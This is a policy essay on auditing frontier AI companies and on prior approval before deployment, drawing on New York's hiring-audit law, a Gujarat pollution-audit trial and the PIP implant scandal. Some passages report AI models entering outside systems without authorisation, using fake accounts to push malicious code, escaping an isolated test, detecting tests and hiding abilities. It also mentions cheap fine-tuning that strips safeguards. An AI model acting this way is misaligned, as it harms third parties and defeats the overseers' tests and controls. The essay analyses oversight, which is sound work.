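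Existing auditors may be too close to the companies they audit. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges points out that METR itself acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

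METR's published record partly answers the concern that companies capture their auditors. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim about automated research, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". A captured reviewer would not publish such findings. But if a company vetoed a review or never invited an evaluator back, there might be no public trace. The strongest objection is that companies can revoke auditors' access, which only a law or a binding contract could prevent. The question of who pays the auditor raises a similar problem.

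Redactions limit what outsiders can learn from an audit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. The report lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. That would let a second set of experts disagree with the auditor, which matters most when the evidence is ambiguous.

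Audits also take money and staff time, as the work on the Hugging Face transcripts showed, and higher levels of assurance require more of both. If only careful companies pay for audits, they put themselves at a disadvantage against careless ones. Brundage and colleagues therefore want wide participation and would reserve the higher levels for greater risks.

Some of the benefit of an independent audit comes before the auditor has read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had got into real outside systems without authorisation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff, while collecting transcripts for METR in August, found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts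 and found nothing else as serious. Staff might have found the missing set eventually, but they found it because they were preparing transcripts for an outside reviewer.

A more basic objection is that there is no settled standard to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing, because there are no agreed methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. She would rather the evidence were public, so that many researchers could argue about it and develop standards.

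Anthropic's eight claims partly answer this objection, because they are structured and METR could say where it found the argument weak. But they are not standardised, and terms such as "somewhat unlikely" are open to dispute. Brundage and colleagues agree that audits need meaningful standards, and propose using the law, industry best practice and the company's own policies. A company's own policy is a poor standard by itself, because a company that promises little can easily comply. Anthropic's August report lists changes to two of its risk thresholds since the previous report. There may be good reasons for such changes, but an auditor should report them as carefully as the audit's result.

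For now, audits are best at answering narrow factual questions, such as whether the company ran the test it described or whether the filters were on. An auditor with the right records can settle these. Whether a model would try to escape human control is still a scientific question, and an auditor can offer only an informed opinion on it.

Models that recognise tests make even the informed opinion harder to reach. Suppose testers run a model 300 times and never see serious misbehaviour. If it misbehaved in 1% of runs, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But if people use the model a million times a day, a rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. If it can tell the difference, 300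 clean runs may show only how it behaves when it detects a test.

Experts already disagree about what a good test result means. During a test by AISI, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Later models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both examined the behaviour closely but disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were in a test.

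Auditors with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it has recognised a test or is holding back. They can also study logs of real work inside the company, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. Both methods require at least AAL-2 access, which is an argument for moving the leading companies beyond AAL-1 soon. Neither method is reliable enough yet for a clean test result to prove that a model is safe.

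## Whether required audits change behaviour

Outside evaluators have examined frontier AI developers for only a few years, and mostly by invitation, so there is little evidence on how compulsory audits would affect these companies. Experience in fields that have had compulsory audits for longer helps show whether companies carry out the audits, whether auditors report the truth, and whether companies then behave better.

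### Whether companies carry out the audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. It covers employers that use software to score or screen candidates for jobs and promotions. Every year an independent auditor must measure how the software treats people of different sexes and races. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

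The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply with this law, though other discrimination laws still apply.

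Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for audits from 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students searched as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers verified 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) also reports only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

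The evidence does not show that about 95% of these employers broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same product, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. An employer that has published nothing might not use such software, might think its use falls outside the law, or might never have heard of the law. It might also be waiting for an auditor or hiding a bad result.

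Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the rest are violating the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such software elsewhere but not for New York jobs, in order to comply. The law affected that employer's conduct, but nobody can say whether it has reduced discrimination across the city.

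Some employers appear to hide unfavourable audits. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, however, auditors said that many products on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a low ratio could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the maximum fine of $547,500 for a year-long violation.

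Some employers do publish unfavourable figures. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. But an audit usually reports many ratios, so a single low one is not strong evidence that employers publish unfavourable results freely.

The city did little to find out which silent employers were breaking the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline about hiring software never reached the department responsible. The department had checked 32 companies with published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's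 staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same group.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said there was no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violators without them. This is a serious weakness, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software played a part. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

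Enforcement may now get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to list the hiring software they use.

### Whether auditors report the truth

The best evidence on auditors' honesty comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Under the rules, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate.

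Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample contained 473 factories, and they placed about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit cost at most of them.
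- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors had been inventing readings. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but the repeat visits showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory complied. Under the new system, that share fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

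Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives rather than from better auditors.

The factories' conduct also improved, though less dramatically. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Part of that gap came from a few very high readings at the other factories. The researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine, but when they capped the highest readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

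Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator rarely threatened to close a factory that was slightly over the limit, but it usually threatened closure or cut off the power when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a factory risked a severe penalty.

The new system did not get more factories to submit audits. Under either system, roughly three in ten submitted none in a given year, usually because they claimed to be exempt, and the researchers found signs that these included especially dirty factories. As in New York, better auditing did not address the companies that stayed outside the scheme.

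The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but they had not randomised its timing. They also warned that the benefits might fade after two years if auditors and the people checking them began to collude. They tentatively estimated a cost of $1,300 and a benefit of $7,300 per factory.

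### Whether a private certificate protects the public

An auditor can also do everything the rules require and still miss a fraud. In the EU, manufacturers of many medical devices need a certificate from a notified body before selling them. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has authorised to check products. The manufacturer chooses the body and pays its fees. The EU AI Act also relies on notified bodies to check some high-risk AI systems.

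Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants under a certificate from the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. PIP had approval to use medical-grade silicone gel but filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. In 2013, a French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

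According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the evidence. It never had the implants tested, and it never examined PIP's business records, where invoices might have revealed what silicone PIP was buying. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to assess PIP's quality system and design documents.

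The Court largely agreed with this account of the job. It held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The Court left compensation to national law. The German patient who brought the case lost, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, eleven years after the fraud came to light. The EU has since changed its rules for medical devices, and notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

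One scandal doesn't show how often notified bodies fail. But PIP's certificate failed even though the certifier was not dishonest, so the reforms tested in Gujarat would not have been enough unless somebody also tested the product. An AI company could deceive an auditor in much the same way, by writing excellent policies and preparing well for the auditor's visit. The closest equivalent to PIP's invoices would be the company's bills for computing time.

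### Audits without an agreed measurement

A second team could prove Gujarat's auditors wrong by measuring the same pollutant in the same place with the same technology. AI auditors rarely have a measurement that a second team can repeat. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

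The impact ratio is a simple calculation. Under the law, it compares each group with the most successful one, so no ratio should be above 1. Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of published audits, generally because auditors differed over which groups to include in the comparison. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of data on real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores tend to make any software look fair because they don't depend on how it works.

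Missing information caused a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants and had to leave them out of the ratios. Suppose the software advanced *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and there are *x* more applicants whose group is unknown. If all of them belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between these limits:

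*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

In the earlier example, the software advanced 40 of 100 women, and their ratio was 0.8. If another 20 applicants of unknown sex were all women and the software rejected them all, the women's rate would fall to 40/120, or 0.33, and their ratio to 0.67. If it advanced all 20, the rate would rise to 60/120, or 0.5, and the ratio to 1. The published ratio of 0.8 is therefore compatible with both likely discrimination and equal selection rates.

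When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, which is unlikely. If the unknown applicants were instead spread across the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28%. Even that is a lot of uncertainty for audits that some employers and software vendors presented as proof of fairness. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a similar conclusion from a Stanford study, which found that hiring software can pass a bias audit and still discriminate by race and role.

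### What carries over to AI companies

New York's experience suggests that companies should not be the only judges of whether an audit law covers them. The problem is fairly easy to fix for frontier developers, because there are few of them and a regulator can name the ones the law covers. For ordinary business software, the law could require any company that claims an exemption to file its reasons, so that a company that said nothing would at least be in violation.

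Assigning auditors at random requires many of them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors of hiring software, which may be enough. There are too few qualified auditors of frontier developers for random assignment to make much sense. A regulator could instead choose each company's auditor from an accredited list and appoint it for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Above all, the company must not be able to dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome finding.

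Payment from a central fund should carry over well to AI audits. A regulator could charge every developer a levy and pay auditors enough to do the work properly. Some conflict of interest would remain because a company could still end an auditor's access, so the law would need to guarantee access as well as fees.

Re-checks can be applied to AI only for narrow factual questions, such as whether a safety filter was on. A second team should be able to choose which logs to inspect, without giving notice, because PIP showed how easily a company can prepare for an announced visit. The team can also repeat a test if the company has kept the same model version and settings. A model's answers vary between runs, so small differences in the results mean little. The same model could easily fail three times in 300 runs and six times in another 300.

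Paying auditors for accuracy could do harm when they are making a judgement such as "the risk is low", because two auditors who earned more when they agreed would have a reason to guess each other's answer. It would be safer to reward accuracy only on facts that a second team can verify.

Liability rules are harder to design. An auditor that faces no consequences for careless work has less reason to be thorough, but New York's employers had a reason to hide audits that could be used against them in court. A law could limit the use of a company's own audit against it, though this might deprive victims of discrimination of their best evidence. Auditors could be liable for skipping checks they claimed to have made or for ignoring warning signs, which is close to the duty the EU court set out. A court would find it much harder to decide whether a competent auditor should have discovered that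 a model was hiding its abilities, because the methods for detecting this are still unsettled. Compensation may also come very late, as it did for patients with PIP implants, and a small non-profit evaluator could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

Publication works best when the company does not control the archive. Some New York audits disappeared when a newer one replaced them at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. Frontier audits contain too many secrets to publish in full, but a public register could list who was auditing which company, what access they had and what they concluded. If auditors had to register before starting work, a company that suppressed a bad result would leave an entry with no conclusion.

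Even an honest, public audit gives a company little reason to change if nothing happens after a bad result. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the factories in the sample, so their owners knew it might act on what auditors found. Local Law 144 punishes employers for failing to audit but not for what an audit reveals. A law on frontier AI would have to specify what happens after a bad result, whether a fine, an order to fix the problem or a delay to the release.

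## Should deployment wait for approval? The argument and its objections

Delaying a release is the strictest of those consequences, and many people who want testing "before deployment" do not say whether a bad result should delay a release. A law can set very different conditions for a release. The table compares four with ordinary liability, which sets none. The comparison assumes that a test has shown that a new model can help an amateur make a biological weapon.

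| Rule | What the company needs before release | What happens after the bad test |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | An authority's consent | The authority can refuse until the company fixes the problem |
| Passed audit | A certificate from an accredited auditor | The auditor should withhold the certificate, though the company may look for a more lenient auditor |
| Self-certification with penalties | Its own signed statement that the model meets the rules | The company can sign anyway and risk a fine later |
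| Disclosure | A published report of its tests | The company can publish the result and release the model |
| Liability | Nothing | The company can release the model but may have to compensate victims |

If an authority is too busy to respond, a company that needs approval has to wait, while one that certifies itself can go ahead. As a compromise, a law can let a company deploy after a fixed period, such as 60 days, unless the authority objects.

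California nearly adopted a mixture of these rules in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill, SB 1047. As Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, it would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sought damages if a developer's failure to comply led to such harm.

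Liability does not delay deployment, and it leaves the decision to the people who know the model best. It works well when the company can pay for the harm and victims can prove what caused it, but both are unlikely after a catastrophe. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so beyond that point a worse disaster costs it nothing more. The victims of a biological attack might also never learn which model, if any, had helped the attacker. Liability is still useful alongside approval, because an authority will miss some dangers.

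### The case for prior approval

The case for making frontier models wait for an authority's consent depends on four claims:

1. Some of the harm these models could do is severe and hard to reverse.
2. Checks before deployment can find a useful share of the dangers.
3. Developers that compete with one another will check less than the public needs.
4. A public authority can judge the results.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If the harm were easy to reverse, liability would be enough. If checks found nothing, approval would only cause delay. An authority would add little if developers already checked enough, and it would give false reassurance if it could not understand the results.

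Some possible harms are clearly irreversible, since nobody can recall a pathogen or a stolen copy of a model. It is much less clear how likely such events are, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to reduce that uncertainty. That is a reason to begin with disclosure and testing, which produce the evidence an authority would need before it could decide on approvals. Most AI systems cannot do harm of this kind. A bad recruitment tool can treat thousands of people unfairly, but its provider can withdraw it and a court can award compensation. The argument therefore supports prior approval only for a small number of very capable models.

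Testers do find dangers that developers would want to fix, such as Mythos 5's use of fake accounts in AISI's test. The usual objection is that many dangers appear only in use, when millions of people have months to experiment and can connect the model to tools that the testers never tried. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a reasoning model does better on many tasks when it has more time to think, so testers with a small computing budget may underestimate what the model could do for an attacker who can afford much more.

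An authority can partly deal with this by giving conditional approval. The company would first offer the model to a limited group of customers and report what happened, and the authority would then widen or withdraw its approval. This works only while the model stays on the company's own servers.

The claim about competition has support from the industry itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make AI's risks more acute. When Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, Amodei called this a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. (Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of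 training, in which a model learns to predict text.)

But the same delay is evidence that companies sometimes hold back without a law requiring it. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable models in September. Both companies accepted some disadvantages by holding back, so competitive pressure doesn't always decide what companies do. However, both are among the leaders and can tolerate some delay. They can also change their minds, and they cannot make a less careful rival hold back.

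The claim that an authority can judge the results is the weakest of the four. Governments are short of experts, and officials have an incentive to be too cautious. The public will blame them if a model they approved causes a disaster, but hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost when they delay a safe one. Deadlines, published reasons and a right of appeal would help.

An authority would also have to decide how much evidence to demand. In October, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models was low but found the company's evidence inadequate. An authority that required proof of safety would have had to refuse those models, while one that relied on the reviewers' best guess would have approved them. No company could prove a frontier model safe with present methods, so requiring proof would amount to a ban. A more realistic standard would require good evidence on specific dangers,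 such as help with biological weapons, and accept more uncertainty about whether a model might try to escape human control.

### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that applies only at release would miss much of the risk. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, includes charts showing three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable released model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, as Parekh reports. The pause protects the public from misuse, but it may also prolong the time when only the company's own staff and agents can use its strongest models, which an authority that reviews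 only releases could not examine.

Checking earlier, when training or internal use begins, is the obvious remedy, but it has two problems. A model's abilities are hardest to judge while it is still in training, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, and requiring an authority's consent for every experiment would halt ordinary research. It would be more practical to require a review before a company lets a new model act as an agent with wide access to its systems. But that review would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were in a test that was meant to be isolated. Rules on containment are more useful than approval for tests.

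An authority also needs to know when to ask for tests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well staff oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. A sudden rise in the share of research that AI performs would be a good reason to ask for tests before any release was planned, although the figures would not show whether a model was safe.

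### Models that anyone can download

The case for approval is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. The authority should test them without their safeguards, which are cheap to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which further training on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised a model's safeguards. The experiment covered both Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could train further through an API. Companies that offer such training therefore have some of the same problem, but they can still cut off customers' access.

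Restricting open-weight models also has drawbacks, mainly for countries that cannot train their own. Gomes cites research which found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of which offer the specialised chips that AI needs. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's capacity in clusters of such chips. A government or university elsewhere can download an open-weight model and adapt it to local languages and laws. Without such models, it would have to send its data to a foreign company and accept that company's terms.

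Gomes also argues that restriction moves risk elsewhere instead of reducing it, because people turn to smuggled chips, unofficial tools and foreign suppliers that nobody monitors. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. That case shows that some people evade controls on chips, but it doesn't show that they evade controls on models or that controls leave the world less safe.

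Requiring approval does not have to mean banning open-weight models. Most are well below the frontier and would need no review. For a model near the frontier, the authority should ask what its release would add to what people can already download. If an equally capable model is already available, a refusal would have all its usual drawbacks and prevent very little harm. The same problem arises if a developer in another country is about to release such a model, and a national authority cannot solve it alone.

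### What a delay costs

Delay can also cost lives. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and a model that speeds up medical research could save people every week it is in use. A review is worth its cost only if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the benefits it holds up:

*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that a model has a severe flaw, *d* is the share of such flaws that the review catches and the company then fixes, *H* is the harm avoided by each such fix, and *C* is the loss caused by the delay. Flaws that the company would have fixed anyway do not count towards *d*, and *C* includes only what the new model would add to the models people already have.

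The numbers in this example are invented to show how the formula works. Suppose *p* is 1%, *d* is 30% and *H* is $200 billion. The review would then prevent an expected 0.01 × 0.3 × $200 billion = $600 million of harm. If the new model is worth $5 million a day more than existing ones and the review takes 60 days, the delay costs $300 million, so the review is worthwhile. The next table changes one input at a time.

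| Input changed | Range | Expected harm avoided | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $600 million | $300 million |
| Chance of a severe flaw (*p*) | 0.1% to 5% | $60 million to $3 billion | $300 million |
| Share caught and fixed (*d*) | 10% to 60% | $200 million to $1.2 billion | $300 million |
| Harm avoided (*H*) | $1 billion to $10 trillion | $3 million to $30 billion | $300 million |
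| Benefit lost per day | $1 million to $50 million | $600 million | $60 million to $3 billion |

Doubling *p*, *d* or *H* has the same effect on the result, but *H* matters most because its range is by far the widest, which reflects disagreement about how bad the worst plausible outcome is. Even if they agree about everything else, someone who expects that outcome to be an expensive computer failure will oppose prior approval, and someone who expects a pandemic will support it. With the other inputs unchanged, the review breaks even when *H* is $100 billion. If *H* is $500 million, the level of damage in California's bill, the review would prevent an expected $1.5 million of harm, which would justify a delay of about seven hours. Prior approval therefore makes sense for possible catastrophes, while disclosure, penalties and liability are better suited to lesser harms.

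The formula also helps explain why a company might release a model too early. Suppose the company would bear the whole $300 million cost of waiting but only a tenth of the harm. A review that would save everyone together $600 million would save the company only $60 million, so the company would skip it.

A longer review is not always better. With the same invented numbers, a 14-day review that catches 10% of severe flaws has a net benefit of $130 million, compared with $300 million for the 60-day review. If extending the review to 90 days raised the share caught only to 33%, the net benefit would fall to $210 million. If the authority wrongly held back one safe model in 20 for an extra year, the average cost of a review would also rise by about $90 million.

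### Which models should need a review

No authority could review every model, so the law needs a simple test for which ones to review. Many proposals and some existing laws use a compute threshold. The developer can estimate the number of operations training will take before it begins, and outsiders may be able to check the number by counting chips. SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and later added a minimum cost of $100 million. The 10²⁶ threshold was a rough way to capture the next generation of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research had identified it as the point at which models become dangerous.

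The method began to fail shortly after the veto, when OpenAI released o1, which reasons before it answers, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have been below the threshold. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That figure covers the later stages of training as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. One person who replied to the post suggests that Anthropic's largest models probably did exceed 10²⁶. Even so, a law with that threshold would have missed most of Anthropic's new models this year.

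Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but it would then cover many older and weaker models. They would also have to define which operations count toward it. Suppose a company uses 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ to generate the artificial data it learns from. The model is above the threshold only if the operations used to generate the data count. Lawmakers would have to decide whether failed training runs count too, and companies have a reason to choose whichever way of counting keeps them under the threshold.

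Capability tests measure the danger more directly. The Frontier Model Forum describes an assessment in which novices attempt simulated key steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. The main drawback is that the test requires a good deal of time and a finished or nearly finished model, so an authority cannot use it to decide which training runs to worry about.

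Cheaper tests go out of date as models improve. MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, once separated strong models from weak ones. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to about 90% in 2025, close to the practical maximum of 93% (about 6.5% of the questions contain errors). A legal trigger based on a test like this would soon stop distinguishing between models, so the authority would need the power to replace its tests without new legislation.

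OpenAI's leaders have proposed another measure, perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued on 22 November that developers should use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If *q* is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, then:

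loss = average of −ln *q*

perplexity = *e*^loss

A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would promise not to cross a limit based on loss and other measurements until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, then called on 30 November for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, but did not say who would enforce them.

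Perplexity reflects better training methods as well as more computing power, so it avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural measure for many possible limits. Kaplan replied on 4 December that perplexity is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and use tools. Companies can change a model's perplexity by altering how they train or test it. And a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

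The figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), which summarizes Kaplan's reply, and they support Kaplan on the first drawback. The last column is Anthropic's index of general capability, where higher is better.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

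A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so only the trends are comparable between companies.

Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would be harder to game but also harder to write into law. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of the problem by basing coverage on the developer instead of the model. Their rule would cover companies whose yearly spending on AI research passed a set amount, which they expected would include five to ten American firms. It would apply to internal models and security as well as releases. It could miss a small company that found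 a much cheaper way to train a powerful model, which is a more serious concern than it was in 2025, given Anthropic's figures.

The best arrangement probably combines all four measures. Spending would determine which companies have to report to the authority, and capability tests would determine which of their models need approval. Compute and perplexity would give early warning that a model is due for a test.

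### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's latest proposal for legislation has much of this structure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei sets out five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever a frontier model started training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents.
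- Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do.
- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
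- A qualified agency would stop companies from training or deploying models that crossed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh describes the powers to block training as close to a licence to train. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for using these powers, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Amodei also thinks companies that comply should still be liable for harm. In September Amodei also considered limiting the computing power used to make models more capable, but now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

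Some critics think the plan is much too weak. Anthropic has begun a voluntary version with a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and imagines that six more generations of models might be enough to reach dangerous abilities. Over six generations, the voluntary version would add 84 days in total and the legal version 360 to 540. The longer delay is more useful, though companies could continue their research with older models during the waits.

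Others think the plan serves Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term refers to companies bending regulation to their own advantage, for instance through rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had raised a related worry about Amodei's September essay. Karpf agreed that competition was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

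Anthropic has a conflict of interest. It would benefit if rules slowed its challengers, and Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports to China, where many of those challengers are. The support that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX gave to the September essay does not rule out self-interest, since they would also benefit from rules that kept newcomers out. But several parts of the plan are hard to explain as self-interest. The government could stop Anthropic's own training runs, states could pass stricter laws, and victims could still sue. A public agency with such powers would also partly answer Karpf's objection to self-regulation.

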